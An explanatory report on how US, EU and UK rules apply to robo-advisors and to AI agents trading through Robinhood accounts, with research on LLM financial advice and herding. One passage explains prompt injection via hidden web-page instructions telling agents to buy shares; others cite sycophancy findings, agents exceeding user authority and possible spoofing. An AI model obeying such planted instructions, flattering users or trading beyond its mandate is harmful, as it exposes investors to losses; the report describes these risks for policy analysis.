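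The complaint that the rule was too broad was strong, because a firm that has to search every spreadsheet for conflicts may well stop using some that are harmless. The complaint is weaker against a narrower rule. The conflicts that cost robo-advisors' clients the most were in target allocations and lists of funds, and a rule limited to those would have exempted nearly all other software.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (SEC, 2025) states that the agency doesn't intend to issue a final version. *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (Swan and Appelman, 2025) notes that any future attempt would need a new proposal and a new round of public comment.

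### The US position in late 2026

No federal standard specific to AI advice has replaced the proposal, so the older duties still apply. For the year that began in October 2026, the SEC (2026) told its examiners to focus on advisers' fiduciary obligations, conflicts and recommendations, among other subjects. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that brokers also face new reviews under Regulation Best Interest.

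The SEC's 2027 exam priorities refer to AI as "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to use that term, according to *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026). A year earlier, examiners planned to check whether firms described their automated tools accurately and whether the resulting advice met the firms' legal obligations, according to *SEC 2026 Examination Priorities* (Dorsey, 2025). Hunter cites a law firm's reading that the new list focuses more on how firms protect themselves against threats such as deepfakes. Examiners can still inspect an algorithm's advice, but the new list gives it less prominence.

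Clients don't learn much about AI from the firms' documents. Green (2026), in *RIAs flag AI risk in Form ADV more often than they admit*, describes a study of 388 advisers' brochures, which found that 23.7% disclosed using AI and 27.6% mentioned its risks. The researchers warn that these figures depend on the counting method.

Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division responsible for investment advisers, has been more cautious about AI that acts than about AI that advises. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports on his January 2026 speech about voting at shareholder meetings. He encouraged advisers to use AI tools but said that models that can carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement. Applying that caution to the $420 rebalancing trade would be odd, because discretionary managers' software has made such trades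 without human approval for years.

A month later Daly suggested that funds let investors question an AI agent trained on fund documents, according to Orrick (2026). He left open whether such a tool would count as marketing or investment advice, and who would be responsible for its mistakes, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026). The duties of AI developers, and of brokers that let outside agents trade, are just as unsettled. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats in Congress have asked the SEC to explain its view.

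### One test for advice and management in the EU

The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, has applied since 2018. It requires a suitability test both when a firm recommends an investment to a client and when it manages her portfolio. The firm must find out about three things:

- her knowledge and experience of investing
- her financial situation, including her ability to bear losses
- her objectives, including her tolerance for risk

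If the firm can't get this information, it must not recommend anything to the client or trade for her. When a client orders a complex product without advice, the firm applies a weaker test of whether she understands the risks, and it can often skip this test for simple products.

The detailed rules explicitly keep a firm fully responsible for the suitability test when it uses an automated system, whether the system makes a recommendation or decides to trade. A bank therefore can't blame its software supplier for an unsuitable portfolio.

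An adviser must give a retail client a report, normally before she trades, that explains why the recommendation suits her. It must keep checking suitability only if it has promised periodic assessments. A portfolio manager must keep checking throughout and must usually send a statement every quarter. It must also tell her on the same day if her portfolio has fallen by 10% since the start of the reporting period. This warning keeps her informed, but it also gives a nervous client a reason to sell at a bad moment. For both services, the firm must keep records for at least five years.

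The test leaves firms a lot of freedom. Scherer and Lehner found that some German robo-advisors collected eight facts about a client and based the portfolio on one of them. A firm can do this and still pass the test if the portfolio fits the client's objectives and she can bear the losses and understand the risks. The law specifies which facts firms must take into account, but not how many percentage points each fact should add to or subtract from the portfolio's allocation to shares.

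The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, covers robo-advice in its 2023 guidelines on suitability. Firms should tell clients how far humans are involved and how the clients' answers affect the result. They should also document the algorithm's design, test it, control changes and suspend the advice if they find an error that could make it unsuitable. These expectations are close to the American ones from 2017, but the ESMA guidelines state more explicitly who is responsible.

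In a May 2024 statement on AI, ESMA said that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. It asked firms to test their AI systems and keep records of how they use them. The statement also covers staff who use a public chatbot without their managers' knowledge. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but not investment advice.

The EU is also reforming its retail investment rules. In 2023 the European Commission proposed banning some of the commissions firms receive for selling products, and letting independent advisers use a shorter suitability test for simple, diversified, low-cost investments. Most robo-advised portfolios fit that description. A provisional deal between negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament in December 2025 tightens the conditions for commissions but doesn't ban them. Member states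 need time to write the changes into national law, so robo-advisors still work under the existing suitability test in late 2026.

### Good outcomes and targeted support in the UK

The UK kept a similar suitability test for advice and portfolio management after it left the EU. Since July 2023 a broader standard, the Consumer Duty, has also required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives.

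Britain's Consumer Duty also applies to brokers that give no advice, so it covers an app's design in a way that the American definition of a recommendation doesn't. Firms must check whether customers get fair value and understand what they are buying. If a firm sets a high default cash share and its own data show that the cash earns too little, disclosure probably won't be enough. But a customer can't sue a firm simply for breaching the duty. She can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation, or leave enforcement to the regulator.

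In April 2026 the UK also introduced targeted support, a service between general information and personal advice. The Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator, had published the final rules in December 2025. A firm defines a group of customers with something in common, such as a lot of cash and no investments, and designs a suggestion for the whole group. It must reasonably expect the suggestion to leave people in the group better off, and must make clear that it hasn't considered each person's full circumstances. A firm needs permission to offer this service, and the Consumer Duty still applies.

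Suppose the teacher lives in Leeds and has £30,000 in a savings account. Her bank could suggest a diversified fund suitable for people with large cash savings, without giving her the full suitability test. The bank shouldn't include her in that group if she has told it about an expensive debt. But she might get a bad suggestion if the bank hasn't asked about debt and the definition of the group doesn't account for it.

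This is a reasonable risk to take, because many people who would benefit from investing never start. Targeted support also resembles what robo-advisors already do when they sort clients into a few categories and offer each category one portfolio, except that the firm tells the customer the suggestion is for a group. But the customer must still decide whether to act on it, and the firm doesn't have to follow up on her portfolio over the next 30 years.

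### Can software be a fiduciary?

The lawyer Melanie Fein argued in *Robo-Advisors: A Closer Look* (2015) that robo-advisors didn't meet a fiduciary standard. After examining the user agreements of three leading firms, she thought the firms collected too little information to give personal advice, left clients to judge whether the service suited them, and had conflicts of interest despite their marketing.

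In April 2016 the Massachusetts Securities Division published a similar view. It said that fully automated robo-advisors, as then structured, might be inherently unable to act as fiduciaries, because they didn't meet clients, did little to investigate their circumstances and personalised their advice only slightly. Some also declined in their contracts to act in the client's best interest. The Division said it would consider applications case by case. Its statement applied only to firms that register with the state, so it didn't stop the large robo-advisors, which register with the SEC.

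One reply is that the firm owes the fiduciary duty and the algorithm is only its tool, as a spreadsheet is for a human advisor. A company can't feel loyalty either, but courts have long treated companies as fiduciaries. The SEC also places the duty on the firm, and Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers* interprets the 2017 guidance as recognising that robo-advisors are fiduciaries.

This answers the claim that a machine can't owe a duty, but Fein and Massachusetts also claimed that the firms weren't careful enough. Defenders reply that an adviser and its client can agree on a limited service. A robo-advisor that promises only to invest one account can do that carefully without drawing up a full financial plan, just as an optician isn't negligent for failing to check your heart. The SEC's staff accepted limited services in 2017, so long as firms didn't present them as comprehensive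 financial plans.

Megan Ji argued in *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* (*Columbia Law Review*, 2017) that nothing in the structure of robo-advisors prevents them from meeting the duty of care, and that regulators should worry more about loyalty, because a firm can build its conflicts of interest into an algorithm. The SEC's cases since then mostly support her. In its settlements with Wealthfront, Schwab, Betterment, SoFi Wealth and Ally Invest, the main problem was what the firm had failed to tell clients, and in several of them the firm's own income was part of the reason it didn't tell them. None of the cases depended on showing that the software had misjudged a particular client's tolerance for risk.

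That may be partly because misjudgements are harder to prove. Regulators can compare a firm's code with its marketing, but they can't look up the teacher's true risk aversion. In the 2021 examinations, many firms hadn't tested whether their advice matched clients' objectives, which suggests that Fein and Massachusetts had a point about care.

The defenders are still right that an automated firm can be a fiduciary, and a human advisor who asks three careless questions is no better than a short questionnaire. But offering a limited service doesn't justify ignoring a serious problem outside its scope. An optician who notices signs of a serious disease should tell the patient, even though she came in for glasses. If the teacher links her bank accounts and the data show a credit-card debt at 20% interest, it is hard to call a robo-advisor careful if it keeps investing her deposits without mentioning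 the debt.

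## AI agents that trade through a client's brokerage account

Since May 2026, Robinhood has let customers use an AI agent to trade for them, but no firm accepts an adviser's duties for what the agent does. By contrast, a client whose robo-advisor ignores her credit-card debt knows which firm to complain about.

### How an agent places a trade

Robinhood launched the service on 27 May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). Customers connect an AI agent from another company, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, to a Robinhood account. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems work with outside apps. A language model on its own only produces text, but through MCP it can use tools that each do one job. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the early tools included ones for looking up balances and share prices and for simulating, placing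 and cancelling orders.

Suppose the teacher moves $1,000 into one of these accounts and asks her agent to put 70% in a share fund and 30% in a bond fund. The agent checks her cash, looks up the prices and works out how many units to buy. It can simulate the orders to check for warnings before placing them. Wealthfront's software does much the same, but it follows steps its programmers fixed in advance, while the agent works out the steps for each request. The teacher's next request could be completely different. The examples in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* include buying $100 of a stock whenever it falls by 2% in a day, and building a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain".

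The agent can trade only in this separate account, but it can read the balances, holdings, order history and account numbers of every account the customer has at Robinhood. This can be useful, for instance if the agent notices that her other account already holds mostly technology shares. Once the data reaches the AI company, though, that company's terms govern it and Robinhood's security no longer protects it.

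The separate account therefore protects the teacher's savings better than her privacy. If the agent spends her $1,000 on shares in companies that all go bankrupt, she still has the $9,000 she kept elsewhere. At launch, agents could trade only ordinary shares and funds, so $1,000 was the most she could lose. Finder reports that they can now trade options and crypto too. An option is the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, and Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. If agents can use those strategies, she could lose more than $1,000.

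### With or without approval

In September 2026, Robinhood announced agents that customers can set up inside its app without connecting anything (Robinhood, 2026). *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user could choose from two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model, then give instructions in plain English.

By default, the customer must approve each trade, which gives the agent about as much authority as the Indian brokerage's one-click tool. If she turns this setting off, the agent can trade alone, and she still bears any losses (PYMNTS, *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off*, 2026). It then has about as much authority as Wealthfront's software, but it can buy almost anything Robinhood sells.

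Agents from outside companies have had weaker controls. At launch, Robinhood promised only that agents would show customers their orders "when appropriate", and Finder reports that Robinhood is still rolling out the approval setting for these agents. Until the broker itself blocks unapproved orders, the customer has to rely on the agent to ask her first, so the safeguard depends on the software it is meant to check.

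Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which turns a request into a standing instruction. An agent could check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold, or look for opportunities overnight. The customer can switch a Loop off at any time.

More than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by late September, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses a day per account, but a use can be a price lookup rather than a trade. A month later the accounts held more than $250 million, according to a transcript of Robinhood's earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,700 per account, or less if many more customers had joined by then. The total is less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform, so most customers are still experimenting with small sums or staying away.

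Roberts reports that eToro, Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents through MCP. In September Robinhood was the only brokerage to offer agents at scale to people without technical skills.

### Who answers for a bad trade

Under Robinhood's terms, every trade an agent places counts as the customer's own investment decision. The customer must monitor the account and make sure the agent works as she intended. Robinhood "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, according to its *Put institutional power to work*, and doesn't accept responsibility for losses from their decisions.

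A discretionary robo-advisor keeps most of these jobs in one registered firm:

| Job | Discretionary robo-advisor | Agent in a Robinhood account |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the client | The firm must ask enough to advise her properly | Robinhood's terms leave it to the customer |
| Building and testing the software | The firm answers for it, even if it bought the software | An AI developer, largely outside securities regulation |
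| Choosing investments | The firm's algorithm, from the firm's list | The agent, following the customer's instructions |
| Sending the order | The firm | The agent, through Robinhood |
| Watching the account | The firm | The customer |
| Paying for mistakes | The firm, if it was negligent or broke its duties | The customer, under Robinhood's terms |

The teacher could encounter this difference within Robinhood, because the company also owns a registered investment adviser that manages portfolios under the name Robinhood Strategies. That service owes her a fiduciary duty if it buys her a 70:30 mix of shares and bonds, but if an agent buys her the same mix in an agentic account, she has in effect advised herself.

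Robinhood told Roberts that hosting agents isn't financial advice, and that using one is like asking the internet or a friend. This is a reasonable description of an outside agent. Brokers have long let customers trade with their own software, and nobody expects the broker to check whether a customer's spreadsheet makes sense. It would also be odd to blame Robinhood for a strategy that the customer invented and Claude carried out.

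The comparison with a friend who gives you a share tip is much weaker for the agents inside Robinhood's app, because Robinhood picks the models on offer, connects them to its data, passes on the charges for using them, sells extra sources of information and executes the trades. Its support staff can also review what a customer asked the agent to do and what it did. With those records, Robinhood could do at least some supervision, even if its terms disclaim it.

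The terms don't settle what the law requires. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, list several open questions. If an agent gives investment advice, the adviser could be its developer, the platform that deploys it or the company that licenses it. It is also unclear whether a company that connects the software to the market counts as a broker. The lawyers expect the developer, the platform and the user to dispute responsibility, as people in the crypto industry spent years arguing over whether programmers are liable for what others do with their code.

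Some offences also depend on intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order that you plan to cancel before anyone can accept it, usually to mislead other traders. An agent that learned to place and withdraw orders in this way could move prices without anyone intending it. Husch Blackwell's lawyers think Robinhood's terms suggest that the user would be responsible if the agent broke the law.

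### What brokers and developers want

Some brokers object to software companies staying outside the rules. In April 2026, SEC staff issued a statement letting certain unregistered interfaces help users prepare trades in crypto securities. SIFMA (2026), the brokers' main trade association, asked the SEC to write formal rules instead. It also asked who would be responsible when errors or fraud harmed investors, and warned that disclosure without supervision might not protect them.

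SIFMA's letter isn't about AI agents, but the same gap arises when an unregistered company's software prepares a trade in ordinary shares. The question about errors is still sensible, even though SIFMA's members have a commercial interest here, since they pay to comply with rules that their new competitors avoid.

AI developers have mostly dealt with financial advice through their usage policies. In 2025 OpenAI's policy barred people from using its models to give tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was involved. Anthropic's policy that year listed investment advice as a high-risk use and required businesses offering it to consumers to have a qualified professional review it. These policies restrict what the developers' customers may do, but they don't make the developers responsible to a client whose agent buys the wrong fund.

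### Congress asks the SEC

In June 2026 a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent the SEC 13 questions about agentic trading and asked for answers by the end of July. The Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) published the letter. Its main questions fall into four groups:

- Does a broker still owe customers its usual duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest, when the customer uses an outside agent?
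- When must an agent's developer register as a broker or adviser, and must it act in the user's best interest?
- Has the SEC required safeguards such as limits on order size, approval of trades and transaction logs?
- Has the SEC studied whether agents could trade in herds, or act on false information and prompt-injection attacks?

In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. A web page about a small company might contain an instruction, invisible to people, for any AI reading the page to buy the shares. This doesn't work on a robo-advisor, which doesn't read web pages, but an agent that researches stocks has to read them. The attacker profits if even a small proportion of agents follow the instruction.

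The letter also raises the problem of suitability, since a model may lack information about the user's finances, how much risk she can take or when she needs the money. It urges the SEC to revisit the issues behind the agency's withdrawn proposal on predictive technology.

FINRA had already described several of these dangers in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025). It warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, or reason in so many steps that nobody could trace how they reached a result. FINRA was writing for brokerage firms that use agents themselves, so it didn't address how closely a firm must monitor a customer's agent.

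Its warning about authority is easier to act on if the broker's system enforces the limit instead of leaving it to the agent's instructions. Robinhood can block an agent from trading outside its own account. An instruction such as "Don't put too much in one company" depends on how the agent interprets it. Robinhood also offers limits on the size of each order, which are closer to the account block than to an instruction.

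### The case for waiting

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins argued against rushing to write new rules in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026). He spoke about three weeks before Robinhood's launch, so he wasn't responding to it or to the letter.

Atkins's main precedent is electronic trading in the 1990s. The SEC first permitted new trading systems case by case, then wrote rules that let them register as brokers without meeting all the requirements for a stock exchange. Atkins believes that rules written too early would lock in today's technology and push new businesses abroad. He accepts that opaque models make decisions harder to understand, and that errors could spread quickly through widely used tools. But he thinks existing principles cover these risks, because "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy".

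Robo-advisors are a decent argument for his approach, since the SEC applied the old fiduciary duty to them without waiting for a separate law.

That worked because each robo-advisor was a registered firm that accepted it was giving advice. Atkins's principle is much harder to apply if nobody agrees who deployed the tool. When the teacher connects her own agent, she has arguably deployed it herself. When she uses one inside the app, Robinhood seems more like the deployer, but its terms assign responsibility to her. The SEC could settle this just by deciding which company is responsible, without choosing which models firms may use or dictating how they work. Waiting costs customers more if they bear all the losses in the meantime.

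### How good is the advice?

Researchers have tested language models as financial advisors more thoroughly than as traders. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 invented investors. The investors differed in their attitude to risk, home country, experience, sex and interest in sustainability.

The models generally gave suitable advice and matched the level of risk to the investor. Larger models responded more to investors' characteristics and produced portfolios that were easier to put into practice. The researchers found no discrimination between men and women, but some recommendations favoured investments in the investor's home country, as human investors' choices tend to. In historical data, the portfolios performed about as well as professionally managed ones. This result is limited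 evidence of skill, because the models had learned from text that often revealed which investments did well.

*Biased Echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) found across four studies that models' investment advice increased five problems: too much money in one country, too much in one industry, chasing recent trends, too many actively chosen investments and high costs. Telling the models to avoid these biases helped only partly.

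The two papers disagree less than it seems, because a portfolio can have the right amount of risk for a client and still be badly diversified or expensive. A robo-advisor's short menu of broad funds prevents most of these problems.

Some models also favour certain kinds of investment when the evidence is balanced. In *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025), Lee, Seo and colleagues gave models equally strong invented arguments for buying and selling a stock. Most models tended to favour large companies and to bet against recent price movements. When the researchers added more evidence against a model's first choice, the model often stuck to it. An investor who asks for a neutral view may therefore get a biased one supported by good arguments.

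A model can also lean towards the user's opinion. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They studied personal conflicts, not investing, so the effect may differ in size when someone asks about shares. But a frightened client who tells her agent that she wants to sell everything probably needs an advisor willing to disagree.

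Clients may not notice when the advice is bad. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues had 64 people discuss investments with AI advisors. The advisors were often as good as humans at finding out what people wanted, but struggled when someone's wishes conflicted. When they misunderstood someone, their advice had little effect or steered that person towards unsuitable investments. Participants liked and trusted an extroverted advisor more, even though it gave worse advice. German bank customers similarly followed a banker's advice more often than an algorithm's, although it was no more accurate.

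Tests of trading are rarer, and their results are noisier. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six leading models each traded crypto derivatives with $10,000 for about two and a half weeks. All six had the same data and instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 lost about 63%, and four of the six lost money. One short contest in a volatile market can't establish which model is the better trader, but it does show how much an agent can lose in a few weeks if it has wide scope and can trade with borrowed money.

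All of these results come from older models, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. Newer models should make fewer plain mistakes, such as misreading a client's needs. But greater capability alone may not remove a preference for famous companies or a habit of agreeing with the user, because even a very capable model can have both.

### Inertia with a standing instruction

Robo-advisors show most clearly that people neglect their portfolios, and clients who use agents will probably do the same. Clients who must approve each trade will miss many good ones, as clients did in the British experiment and the French savings plans. If they turn approvals off, the agent will make those trades, but the same inattentive clients are then supposed to monitor an agent that may act at any hour.

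Suppose the teacher tells her agent to buy $100 of one company's shares whenever they fall by 2% or more in a day, which is close to Robinhood's own example. If the shares typically move by about 2.5% a day and their daily returns follow a bell curve, the agent will buy on about 21% of trading days. It will have put all of her $1,000 into one company after ten purchases, or about nine weeks.

The agent has followed her instruction perfectly, and she may have forgotten that she gave it. Under discretionary management, a client who does nothing usually stays in a diversified portfolio that the firm has to look after. Here, she stays in whatever portfolio her last instruction produces, and nobody else is obliged to monitor it.

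Inertia would be useful again if the client gave the agent a better instruction. If she told it to hold two broad funds and rebalance them quarterly, forgetting about it would do little harm. But a robo-advisor offers the same service, and a firm is responsible for it, so people who choose an agent will often want something more adventurous.

### Selling in a panic

Clients whose agents lose money will probably also react as the British participants and Chinese lenders did. They may switch the agent off or change its strategy at the worst moment.

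An agent also makes it easier to sell in a panic. At Wealthfront the teacher can't order the sale of a particular fund. With an agent she can type "get me out of everything", and with approvals off it could sell her shares as soon as the market opens. If she had to work out what to sell herself, she might have time to calm down.

In principle, an agent could slow her down better than a questionnaire can. It could ask whether anything in her life has changed, remind her of what she said before the crash and suggest waiting two days. Vanguard's advisors seem to have kept clients in the service partly through conversations like this. Whether an agent does the same depends on how the developer trained it and what she told it to do, and research on sycophancy suggests that many models would just agree with her.

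### New reasons to trade too much

The main conflict-of-interest worry with agents is how much they trade, whereas robo-advisors' conflicts mostly concerned which funds they chose and how much cash they held. Robinhood, for example, earned $867 million of its $1,424 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from transactions, according to 钛媒体's *Robinhood Q3营收同比增长12%，加密货币交易收入暴跌55%* (2026). Options alone brought in $399 million, more than three times as much as shares.

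AI developers also earn more when agents do more, because they charge by the amount of text a model processes. Roberts reports that Robinhood will pass on the standard rate to customers, although its cheapest model is free until the end of 2026. Robinhood's executives expect the cost of most transactions to be negligible. That is plausible for a simple order but less so for an agent that does research all night.

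The add-ons could easily cost more than the model. Robinhood offers data subscriptions for agents, many of them at $10 a month. A $10 subscription would cost 7% a year on a $1,700 account, compared with the 0.25% that a robo-advisor usually charges. Frequent trading could cost even more. If an agent replaced the whole account every trading day and lost 0.05% to slightly poor prices on each purchase and each sale, it would lose about $430 a year, or a quarter of the money.

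Nobody has shown that Robinhood or a developer has made an agent favor more trading. But they could encourage more trading without changing the model. Suggested prompts, free trials and alerts about unusual market activity might be enough, even though the customer would approve every trade herself.

### Findings that may not carry over

The evidence that robo-advisors help people, from studies in India and at Vanguard, is mainly that they improved diversification. An agent can buy an index fund, but it can just as easily sell one to buy shares in three small companies, which would leave the client less diversified. These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether agents will make people better off.

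The French finding that client control costs only about 0.05% a year also applies to diversified portfolios that drift slowly. If an agent can put a fifth of an account into one stock, approving or rejecting a single trade could matter more than years of neglected rebalancing. The client is less likely to know whether the agent is right. She can quickly see why a robo-advisor proposes selling $420 of a share fund, but an agent may justify a trade with two persuasive pages about a company she has never heard of.

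Robo-advisors were also unusually easy to test. The same questionnaire answers always produced the same portfolio, so Scherer and Lehner could work out which answers affected it. A language model may respond differently to the same question on different days, and its developer may replace the model.

Testers can still run an agent repeatedly, but they can miss rare errors. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one run out of 1,000. A tester who runs it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A customer whose agent runs every trading morning has about a 22% chance of at least one such mistake in a year. With 150,000 such customers, the agent would make about 150 serious mistakes every trading morning.

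### When many agents trade alike

A mistake in one account is a private misfortune, but thousands of agents making the same trade could move prices. Suppose n agents each buy or sell an amount s of a stock, with equal chances of either, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ. Their purchases and sales partly cancel out, and the typical size of what remains (its standard deviation) is:

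net order = s × √(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

If 100,000 agents trade $100 each and decide independently, their net order (buys minus sells) is typically about $32,000. If the correlation ρ between any two agents' decisions is only 0.1, the net order is about $3.2 million, a hundred times larger. An order of that size would hardly be noticeable in the shares of a giant company, but it could overwhelm trading in a small company whose shares normally trade $2 million a day.

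Agents may make similar choices for several reasons. Many will run on the same few models and read the same news. Customers who don't want to pay will tend to pick whichever model is free. Some customers will copy the suggested prompts, and if thousands of them ask for little-known companies in the AI supply chain, the same model may well give many of them the same names.

The experiments are more reassuring than this suggests. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee put language models through a classic laboratory test of herding, in which each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value and can also see what earlier traders did. The models relied mostly on their own clues and followed the crowd less than humans had. However, the researchers could make them herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit when herding was the profitable choice,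 and a customer's agent will usually have a similar instruction.

The experiment also gave each trader a different clue. Real agents may all have the same clue, and they can then act alike without copying one another. Lopez-Lira (2025) raises this concern in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, which simulates a stock market with language models as the traders. The models stuck to the strategies in their instructions, even unprofitable ones, and the market produced both sensible prices and bubbles. Because models respond similarly to similar instructions, many of them could push a price in the same direction.

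Different models at least behave differently, as the spread of results in Alpha Arena shows. A brokerage that offered ten models from ten developers would be safer in this respect than one that offered three models from two developers.

Robo-advisors manage far more money than agents and also make similar trades to one another, but they haven't caused an obvious problem. When they rebalance, they sell whatever has risen and buy whatever has fallen, which tends to steady prices. They also spread their trades across funds that hold hundreds of companies. Agents may follow trends or bet against them, depending on their instructions. Robinhood's agentic accounts hold about $250 million, which is much too little to disturb the whole market but could already affect the price of a thinly traded share.

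If they did, responsibility would be even harder to assign. The SEC could trace SoFi Wealth's switch to its parent company's funds to one decision by one firm. If a new version of a model led 20,000 agents to sell the same share, the sales would count as 20,000 separate customer decisions under Robinhood's terms.
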